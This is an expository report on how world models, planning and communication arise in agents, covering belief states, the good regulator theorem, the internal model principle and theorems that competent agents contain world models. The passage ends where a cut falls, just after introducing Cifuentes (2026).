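# How Planning, Communication and World Models Arise in Agents, and Whether They Generalise

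## What do planning, communication and a world model mean here?

An agent is a system that observes its environment and acts in ways that steer that environment towards some outcomes. A foraging crow, a person crossing a city and a neural network that plays a game are all agents. Some agents have a model of their surroundings, some plan before they act, and some exchange signals with other agents. Control theory, decision theory, biology and machine learning are all relevant to when these properties should arise.

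The processes that produce agents act on behaviour. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, whatever goes on in their heads. Training adjusts a network according to a score that usually depends only on the network's outputs. Two agents that do the same things in the same situations therefore fare equally well, apart from differences in the energy and memory they use. To explain why agents would have a particular internal structure, we have to show that it is the only way to produce the behaviour, or at least by far the most efficient or most likely way.

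### The agent and its environment

Theory usually starts from a loop in which the agent receives an observation of the environment and takes an action, and the environment's state and the action together determine the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its next action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. The loop is an idealisation, since traditional models treat the agent as clearly separate from its environment, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

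*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. The building is partially observable, which means that the robot's observations do not reveal the full state of its environment.

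Their smallest example is a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with the goal in cell 3. The other three cells look identical. The robot can move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into an end wall leaves the robot where it was. A robot that responds only to its latest observation must treat cells 1, 2 and 4 alike, so if it correctly heads east from cell 2, it also heads east from cell 4, into the wall. Choosing at random helps a little, but the robot needs memory to act well.

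Kaelbling and colleagues give it a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given what it has observed. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arrival. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any empty cell, moves east twice and does not see the goal.

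| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

A robot that began in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal at once, so if the robot doesn't see the goal, the probability becomes concentrated at the eastern end.

Regret measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a normalised version, 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability any policy could reach. If the robot gets one more move from the last row of the table, going west reaches the goal with probability about 0.68 and going east with about 0.22. A robot that goes east therefore has a regret of roughly 0.67.

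The classical results show that an agent *can* achieve optimal control using belief states, but, as Nayebi stresses, they leave open whether it has to. A robot with only a step counter and the instruction "east, east, then west" makes the same three moves as one that updates its probabilities and picks the best next step. In some cases, Kaelbling and colleagues also show how to extract a controller with a small finite memory from the full solution.

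### Planning and heuristics

Planning means choosing an action by working out the consequences of possible future actions. Comparing 0.68 with 0.22 is planning one step ahead. The step counter is a heuristic, a rule for choosing an action without working out its consequences. Model predictive control, a standard method in engineering, is a fuller case of planning. As Zhu describes it, the controller solves for a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out only the first, and then solves again from the resulting state.

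Whether an agent plans depends on when the computation happens. An engineer can compute the best action for every situation in advance and store the answers in a robot. The robot then acts with the full benefit of that computation but does no planning itself. *When to Plan* (2026) combines a planner and a reactive policy in one system. The planner uses an accurate world model that the researchers supplied. The policy learned by behaviour cloning (supervised imitation) from trajectories that the planner had generated on familiar tasks. On such tasks, a policy that imitates the planner well can act much as the planner does, but only the planner computes consequences before it acts.

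Heuristics can work well. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end. If agents were selected only for reaching the end of such mazes, we would have no reason to expect them to do anything cleverer.

### Two things called a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. They say the network uses a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate stage that corresponds to a simplified state of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and that stage is enough to determine the motor commands. They add conditions to exclude cases where the correspondence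 follows trivially from the data or the task, and they leave the effects of actions to later work.

They define a state representation, meaning internal variables that record how the world is now. A world model, as we use the term here, is internal information that is enough to predict how the world changes, including in response to actions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between state and dynamics, and treats the dynamics as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In the corridor, the last row of the table is a state representation. Predicting the result of an action, such as a move west, also requires the transition probabilities T, with their values of 0.9 and 0.1.

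Nayebi defines a world model precisely for agents that cannot see the full state. A "test" is a finite sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that might follow. In the corridor, one test would be whether the robot sees the goal at least once if it moves west twice. A predictive world model is any internal mechanism that is enough to determine or approximate the probability of each test's outcome, given the history so far.

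This definition does not require a map or any other component that an engineer could point to. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) separates explicit models, which an agent can query to simulate possible futures, from implicit ones, where the predictive structure is part of a policy or learned representation and influences behaviour without supporting direct simulation. Planning requires a world model because an agent cannot work out consequences without some way to predict them, but an agent may have a world model and never use it to plan.

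Using these terms loosely causes confusion. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated frames look, whereas a specialist in reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. Both can report strong progress, but their results cannot be compared. The label "model-free" is also misleading. As Zhu explains, model-free methods learn a policy, or estimates of future reward, without explicitly constructing a predictive model. The label describes only the method, so the trained network may or may not contain such a model.

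### Communication and mere influence

An agent communicates when it sends a signal whose effect on the receiver explains why the agent sends it. The signal has to work through the receiver's observations and policy. Shoving another robot out of a doorway is not communication, even though its effect may well explain it, because the shove moves the other robot without going through its policy.

A second robot in the office building could learn to reach the lift by following the tyre marks that the first leaves on the floor. The marks influence the second robot and are useful to it, but they are not a signal, because the first robot would leave them even if nobody followed. If training rewards the two robots jointly, the first might come to drive over a patch of wet paint because the trail brings the second to the right place. The trail is a signal if this habit persisted because of the second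 robot's response to it.

The explanation can involve natural selection, training or deliberate intention, so the definition applies to bacteria as well as people. It also does not require honesty, so a false alarm call is communication if the listeners' flight explains why the caller makes it. However, observing a single exchange is rarely enough to tell whether it is communication. When an infected person coughs and bystanders step back, for example, only the history of coughing shows that making them retreat is not the cough's function.

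### From behaviour to structure

*Behavior versus structure*, a short explainer on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), uses the mathematical idea of a function to distinguish an agent's behaviour from the mechanism that generates it. Behaviour is the agent's actions as a function of its observations, and a function is a set of input–output pairs that doesn't specify what procedure produces the output. The expressions x + x and 2x define the same function by different procedures, and quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list through different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it.

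The distinction matters in practice because we can observe behaviour on only some inputs, while the mechanism determines behaviour on all of them. The explainer also claims that agent-like structure does imply agent-like behaviour in general, which seems too strong. A robot that plans flawlessly with a map of the wrong building will perform badly, and may look from outside as though it has no plan.

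The agent structure problem is whether we can also infer structure from behaviour. It has precedents in older research. Within agent foundations, Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019, according to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*. Altair quotes his wording: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

John Wentworth then proposed a general kind of answer in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about which internal structures a selection process, such as evolution, training or the pursuit of profit, will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth describes these structures as "type signatures", a term borrowed from programming. An agent's type signature specifies what its components are, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. The theorem need not mention selection, and can instead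 state a property that all or most optimal policies have.

A year later, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* set out the version that Wentworth most wanted proved, for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 bounty. The claim is that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process. Search here means a subsystem that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, but exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system. It need not try every action in turn. Results that show only equivalent behaviour do not count, and Wentworth includes the good regulator theorem from control theory among them.

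A commenter on the post observed that a black hole literally satisfies the premise, since it pulls in distant matter and confines it to a tiny region. Yet a black hole contains neither a world model nor a search process. Wentworth had meanwhile added that the system must steer *robustly*, a word missing from Kwa's statement. That word alone hardly excludes the black hole, which swallows gas from every direction. A suggestion about nuclear bombs in the same discussion works better. It says that the actions that bring about the outcome should be specific to the starting situation. A bomb does the same thing wherever it goes off, whereas the corridor robot, once it can tell where it is, moves east from cell 2 and west from cell 4.

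Another objection in that discussion is to the conclusion that good agents have separate parts for modelling and planning. Suppose an agent has a separate world model and planner, both of which work by gradual numerical improvement. A second program could start from some plan, sample many candidate world models, score each against the data, and nudge the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, weighted by that model's score. Repeated often enough, this should settle on the same plan, though the program never stores its overall picture of the world. This second program will generally need more computation. A proof that good agents have separate parts therefore probably has to take computation into account, and show that the program that needs the least computation keeps modelling and planning apart.

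Altair's version, from a six-person team project in early 2024, divides agent structure into three parts. A world model starts uninformed and updates on observations, a planning module finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values selects among the predicted results. Altair uses "agent" only for systems with this structure, and "policy" for anything that may or may not be an agent. This report uses "agent" more broadly, for anything that uses its observations to guide its actions, and calls the three-part organisation "agent structure".

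Altair says the hypothesis is not yet a conjecture, since most of its terms lack exact definitions. Wentworth's rules also make it easier to support than to refute: a proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof must rule out all such frameworks. That is reasonable for a claim that is not yet precisely stated, but it means that a counterexample tends to lead to a better premise rather than a refutation. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof, and Dovetail would consider it good news for AI safety, because it would show that systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents internally.

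### Three senses of "generalise"

An agent generalises across tasks when it performs well on tasks or in surroundings that it did not meet during learning. For example, a robot generalises if it has learned one office building and copes in another. Zhu extends the idea to changes in the agent's body, such as new sensors or a different arm. The evidence for this kind of generalisation comes from testing a single agent under new conditions.

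A result generalises across environments when its conclusion still holds in kinds of environment other than the one it assumes. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives a simple example of failure. An agent that stores the world as an array of pixels would do well at Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything a player needs, but the same format can make an agent do very badly elsewhere. A theorem's assumptions set similar limits. Nayebi's result for fully observed environments requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can fall down a stairwell and be unable to climb back up.

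A property generalises across kinds of agent when animals, people and machines all have it, or all have it under the same conditions. Wentworth gives the example that organisms that stay in one place do not usually develop brains. Selection theorems should settle questions such as whether this reflects something about agents in general or only about animals. Whether a property generalises also depends on which kinds are included. In a review of Wentworth's 2021 post, the LessWrong user DragonGod objected that base large language models are powerful but fit the usual picture of an agent badly, and argued that the theorems should cover every product of an optimisation process, whether or not it is an agent.

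## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

The best-known early attempt to infer a controller's internal structure from its success comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that designers of a good controller have to model what it controls. They also concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment, but their proof supports a much weaker claim.

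### The good regulator theorem

In the theorem, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with an action r, and the two together fix an outcome z = ψ(r, s). Each state has a fixed probability, and the regulator sees the state perfectly. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the outcome is always the same.

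Suppose the regulator of a building sees the weather and chooses one of three actions, with these resulting room temperatures:

| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 °C | 26 °C | 32 °C |
| Cool | 8 °C | 14 °C | 20 °C |
| Close the insulated shutters | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

Suppose the three kinds of day are equally likely. On mild days the regulator tosses a coin to choose between heating and closing the shutters, and on other days it always achieves 20 °C. The room is then at 20 °C with probability 5/6 and at 26 °C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always closes the shutters on mild days, the entropy falls to zero.

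The general argument is the same. If a random choice in some state can lead to two different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that have the same outcome, such as heating and closing the shutters on a cold day. Conant and Ashby regard this leftover randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it. This leaves a single action for each state, r = h(s). They call the regulator a model of the system because this function h exists.

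A regulator that heats on cold days, closes the shutters on mild days and cools on hot days passes the test, and you can tell the weather from its actions. But a regulator that closes the shutters every day also passes. Its h gives the same action in every state, so the regulator contains no information about the weather and doesn't need a thermometer. The paper's abstract claims an isomorphism, which would normally mean a one-to-one match, but the proof establishes only a function. Harwood (2024), in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, also notes that a good regulator may do the same thing in every state, and does not think it sensible to call such a regulator a model.

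The measure of success is also odd. The shutters would score just as well if they kept the room at 35 °C, because entropy depends on how much the outcome varies, not on whether anyone wants it. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial, which seems fair.

### Storing information before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repairs the theorem in two steps. He first gives the regulator an observation that may not reveal the full state, and has it maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcome) instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as though it had calculated the probability of each state given its observation and chosen its action from those probabilities alone. This result still doesn't show that the regulator's internal structure includes such a calculation.

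His second step adds memory. Suppose a market trader studies the sky and a barometer in the morning. At noon she learns the cost of covering her stall, as a fraction c of the damage rain would do. By then she has only what she remembers of the morning's evidence. Covering the stall is worthwhile if the probability of rain is greater than c.

If c is always one half, she needs to remember only whether rain was more likely than not. But if c can be anything between 0 and 1, a morning with a 0.6 chance of rain and one with a 0.7 chance must leave different memories, because the best choice differs when c is 0.65. Two mornings with the same chance of rain can leave the same memory, even if the clouds were different. The smallest memory that allows perfect choices therefore holds only the probability of rain.

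Wentworth's theorem generalises this example, under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep the early part until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without losing optimality.
- The later information can set enough different tasks that any two different probability distributions over the state call for different choices in at least one of them.

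The stored information must then be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's state given the early observations, although the regulator may encode it in any format. If storage were unlimited, the trader could keep a full log of her barometer readings and wait until noon to calculate any probabilities.

Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one establishes something about internal structure. But the trader stores only a belief state, which is not a world model because it includes no rule for how the weather changes. The theorem yields a world model only if the unknown "state" includes how the environment responds to actions. It also requires perfect decisions, so it doesn't cover a trader who rounds 0.64 and 0.66 to the same number, even though she would rarely lose anything by doing so. Theorems based on competence at many goals also use a variety of tasks, but some of them allow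 for imperfect agents.

Wentworth was unsure whether his first step would also work for entropy. A regulator can maximise expected utility separately for each observation, but it can't minimise overall entropy that way. For example, if cold days always end at 20 °C and hot days always end at 26 °C, the outcome is certain on each kind of day but varies overall. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows that the step still works. Suppose the regulator randomises between two actions after some observation, choosing the first with probability q. The overall distribution of outcomes is then qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the overall distributions it would get by always choosing the first or the second action after that observation. A mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of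 the fixed choices must give a lower entropy than randomising. The same reasoning applies if the regulator acts differently after two observations that imply the same probabilities for the state. The proof also allows for noise in the outcome.

Harwood says that the result concerns the regulator's behaviour and doesn't show what is inside it, so the shutters still satisfy it. In the comments, a reader objected that a room thermostat regulates without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem's setup leaves out time and feedback from the outcome. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model, and suggested the internal model principle for systems that run over time.

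### Cancelling a disturbance that repeats

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the classic version of control theory's internal model principle in 1976. Suppose an engine pushes a platform up and down in the repeating pattern 0, 1, 0, −1. A controller measures only the platform's displacement from level, the error e, and applies a correction u. The error at time t is eₜ = dₜ + uₜ, where dₜ is the engine's push.

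A controller that only pushes back in proportion to the latest error can't keep the platform level. If the error reached zero and stayed there, the controller would stop pushing, and the engine would move the platform again. To hold the error at zero, a controller has to keep producing 0, −1, 0, 1 while its input stays at zero, so the pattern must come from its internal state.

The engine's push reverses every two steps, so dₜ = −dₜ₋₂. A controller that works is

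uₜ = −uₜ₋₂ + eₜ₋₂

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's push d | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the error is zero, the controller follows uₜ = −uₜ₋₂, the same law as the engine, and this law is its internal model. The model works for any push from the engine, because the early errors reveal the push's size and timing, but it fails if the engine changes to a different rhythm. Conant and Ashby thought that a regulator working from errors alone must leave some variation in the outcome. Here the variation ends after a single error, because the disturbance is perfectly predictable.

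*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) sets out the assumptions of the classic theorem. The plant (the thing being controlled) follows linear laws that do not change over time, and feedback can stabilise it. A separate linear system of finite size, which the controller cannot influence, generates the disturbances and targets, and these signals neither die away nor grow. The same controller must also regulate perfectly even if the plant differs slightly from its specification. Under these assumptions, the controller must contain a copy of the system that generates the signals, such as an oscillator for a sine wave or an integrator (a running total) for a constant push, but it does not need a copy of the plant. For nonlinear systems, the guarantees usually hold only within limited regions, and an internal model is not always necessary.

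Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham that does not require linearity. Hepburn and Wonham assume that the environment runs on its own, that the whole system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there, and that the controller stops responding to the plant once it has succeeded, as the platform's controller does. The controller then models the whole settled system, in the sense that its states are a simplified version of the system's states and change in step with them. To conclude that the controller models the environment alone, they must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

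Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate. They also point out that many controllers keep responding after they succeed. If there is noise and the target allows some margin, the controller has to react to the noise to stay within the margin. Their definition of a model also admits trivial cases, such as a controller with only one state, in which the controller's state reveals nothing about the rest of the system.

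### Beliefs that an observer attributes

An ordinary thermostat lets the temperature vary within a band, so the internal model principle does not apply to it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to the thermostat. The theorem assumes that the agent and its environment influence each other in discrete steps without randomness, but the agent need not observe everything.

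Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, a thermostat reads the temperature. It turns the heating off at 21 °C or above, turns it on at 19 °C or below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The theorem begins with a good set, which contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. If the room should stay between 19 °C and 21 °C, the good set has six combinations, on or off at each of 19, 20 and 21 °C.

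Two of these combinations are unsafe. With the heating on at 21 °C, the room would reach 22 °C at the next step, and with the heating off at 19 °C, it would fall to 18 °C. The other four form a loop: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to the start. They make up a regulating set, which is a non-empty part of the good set that is "forward-closed", Virgo and colleagues' term for a set that the system never leaves once it is inside. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

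The belief map then assigns to each state x of the agent the environment states y that occur with it in the regulating set R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when it is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. Each belief is a set of possible temperatures, with no probabilities assigned to them.

The states attributed to the thermostat count as beliefs only if they change in a reasonable way as evidence arrives. If the heating is on and the room is at 19 or 20 °C, it will be at 20 or 21 °C one step later. If the thermostat then reads 21 °C, it switches off and its new belief is "20 or 21". If it reads 20 °C, it stays on and its belief is still "19 or 20". Both beliefs include the true temperature. A reasonable update can discard some of the information in the reading, as long as it doesn't rule out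 a temperature that is consistent with the evidence.

The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is met. It needs so few assumptions because both descriptions refer to the same set of pairs. The proof matches never leaving the set with consistent updating, the set being non-empty with at least one state having a possible belief, and staying inside the good set with believing that the goal is met.

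Virgo and colleagues stress two qualifications, one of which is that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so its only "belief" is that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. By contrast, a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in has beliefs that change during the case. The theorem covers both, and the paper offers no measure of where an agent lies between these extremes.

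The other qualification is that the model belongs to an observer's interpretation. The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as good, and which regulating set to use. Someone who only wanted to keep the pipes from freezing could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. The choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. But the rule that heating adds one degree per step is part of the observer's description of the room. The thermostat has only a switch, and the theorem does not show that the thermostat could predict anything.

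Ruffini tries to measure the model without choosing a goal. He compares the lengths of the shortest computer programs that could produce the record of the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. The regulator is good if turning it on shortens this program, and Δ is the number of bits saved. It contains a model if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world, and the number of bits saved, M, measures how much of a model it has. His theorem is that, given the regulated record, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). When Δ is large, pairings in which the world and regulator share little information are therefore very improbable.

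This is evidence for a model but not proof of one. The probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with compression software. The shutter rule "always close them" is a very short program, so it can share only a few bits of information with the weather, yet it turns a complicated temperature record into a constant one. A building could easily work that way, even though Ruffini's bound makes this pairing extremely improbable.

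### Intelligence without representation

Conant and Ashby told designers to start by building a model. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the opposite advice in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). One of his robots had a layer of control that steered it away from obstacles, another that made it wander and a third that sent it towards distant places. All three ran at once, without a central map or planner. Brooks argued that explicit models get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence, and that a robot should instead use the world itself as its model, sensing it again whenever it needs to.

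The vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in the 1980s are simpler still. In one of them, the left light sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel. The wheel further from a lamp turns faster, so the vehicle steers towards the lamp without any memory. Randall Beer studied a simulated agent with a small evolved neural network that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, scanning each object by moving from side to side beneath it. In a 2003 analysis, Beer explained how the agent tells the shapes apart through the joint dynamics of agent and object, rather than through an internal symbol for "circle".

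Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's and Beer's work as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. Strictly speaking, the 1970 theorem is too permissive for such agents to contradict it. A vehicle that always responds in the same way to the same light would count as a model if it were optimal, and if it isn't optimal, the theorem doesn't apply. The internal model principle doesn't cover such agents either. Brooks's robot only has to avoid the furniture, which doesn't require holding an error at exactly zero, and it keeps responding to its surroundings while it succeeds.

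Wentworth's conditions better explain why these agents manage so well. Brooks's robot can look at an obstacle when it needs to avoid it, so it has little reason to store information in advance. Beer's agent has internal states that carry over from one moment to the next, but it has only one task, so it only needs to keep the information that determines whether it should catch or avoid an object.

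Virgo and colleagues place such agents between the doorstop and the detective. Their theorem implies that all the successful ones have a model of some kind, so it doesn't show whether Beer's agent has the kind of model Brooks would have rejected. By Ruffini's measure, having a model is a matter of degree, and a Braitenberg vehicle can have only a very small one because its wiring takes so few bits to describe.

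Brooks's advice depends on the agent being able to get the missing information from the world when it has to act. In the four-cell corridor, the robot can't get it by looking again from the same place, so it needs some memory.

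## When does competence at many tasks require a predictive world model?

Wentworth's market trader has to remember the probability of rain because she doesn't know in advance what it will cost to cover her stall. Several theorems since 2024 apply similar reasoning to the rules by which the world changes. They show that if an agent does well across many environments or many goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct those rules.

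### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that if an agent continues to make good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever the agent's architecture and training. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when something interferes with one of them.

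Suppose a lift has a lamp that lights up when the lift has power. Normally, a robot only needs to know that the two occur together. If someone takes out the bulb, a robot that treats the lamp as the cause of the power won't use the lift, even though it still works. A robot that chooses well across changes such as missing bulbs and power cuts must have some information about which causes the other.

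The theorem makes strong assumptions about the agent. As Nayebi notes, it assumes a bound on the agent's maximum regret, so one bad failure is enough to break that assumption. It also assumes a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in the same situation.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities don't change over time.

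Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, specifically causal knowledge, than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, a robot that pursues different goals around the same lift needs to know how likely it is to find the power on and the lamp lit, but these probabilities don't determine whether the power affects the lamp or the lamp affects the power.

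Here, a goal consists of sub-goals. Each sub-goal requires the agent to reach one of a set of state-action combinations, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal requires the agent to achieve at least one of several sequential goals, and its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

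An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every composite goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could reach. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported with probability 0.8, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so with probability at least 0.72. The definition does not restrict how the agent chooses its actions or require its preferences to be consistent.

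### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose someone paints numbers on the floor of the four-cell corridor, so that the robot always knows where it is. We want to find out from its choices how often a move east from cell 2 leads to cell 3. The true probability is 0.9. We give the robot a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Start by moving west. Then, in ten attempts at moving east from cell 2, arrive in cell 3 at most k times.
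- Start by moving east. Then, in ten such attempts, arrive in cell 3 more than k times.

The robot has to return to cell 2 between attempts, but it has unlimited time and can reach every cell, so a sensible policy will always get it there eventually. Its chance of success therefore depends only on the transition probability and on its first move, which commits it to one of the alternatives.

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k arrivals | Best first move |
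|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.987 | East |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | East |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | East |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | West |

An optimal robot switches from east to west at k = 9, and 9/10 is the correct probability. On a more slippery floor, where moves succeed with probability 0.7, it would switch at k = 7. The switch always comes at the median number of arrivals.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. With δ = 0.5, the robot could move east at k = 9, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651, but it couldn't move west at k = 8, because 0.264 is less than half of 0.736.

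Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate P̂ of the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with true probability P, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The first move takes one sub-goal and each attempt takes two, so 25 attempts need a depth of 51. For a transition with probability 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

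| Goal depth n | Attempts | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

An agent that does a tenth as well as the best policy on goals of depth 501 therefore reveals about as much as one that does nine-tenths as well on goals of depth 51. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth increases.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. When n = 501 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.001 can be as large as 0.002. That is twice the probability, so the bound doesn't require the agent to know whether the event ever happens.

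Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of a myopic agent, which pursues only goals for the very next step, put no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent performs perfectly. For example, a robot in cell 2 that has to be in cell 3 at the next step should move east whether that works with probability 0.9 or 0.6. More generally, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so any set of choices would be consistent with such an environment, whatever its transition probabilities.

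### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes from any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount.

They used simpler queries than in the proof, comparing an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. In the corridor, we could ask the robot to choose between making a given number of successful moves in a row and having a single move fail. The probability of 21 successes in a row is 0.109 and of 22 is 0.098, while the probability of one failure is 0.1. An optimal robot therefore switches to the failure when the run reaches 22 moves, which shows that each move succeeds with a probability between about 0.897 and 0.901.

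At every level of experience and every depth of goal, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered much of the transition function:

| Maximum goal depth | Average error after 500 steps of experience | Average error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
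| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Agents that could handle deeper goals with an average regret of at most 0.04 also gave more accurate world models. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth, as the theorem's bound does.

However, Richens and colleagues designed these agents to learn a transition model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the extraction method can recover such a model from the policy alone, but it doesn't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

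Most of the error that remained at depth 600 probably came from the agents' own models. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. After 100 tries, its estimate of a 0.2 probability will typically be off by about 0.03.

The method can recover what an agent believes even when the belief is false. If a robot wrongly believes that its moves succeed 70% of the time and chooses accordingly, its choices will reveal 0.7. Richens and colleagues show that the same bound applies to an agent's subjective model if δ measures how well the agent does according to that model, but this version assumes from the start that the agent has one. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its choices reveal little of the model.

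### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The original theorem applies only to deterministic agents in fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both restrictions.

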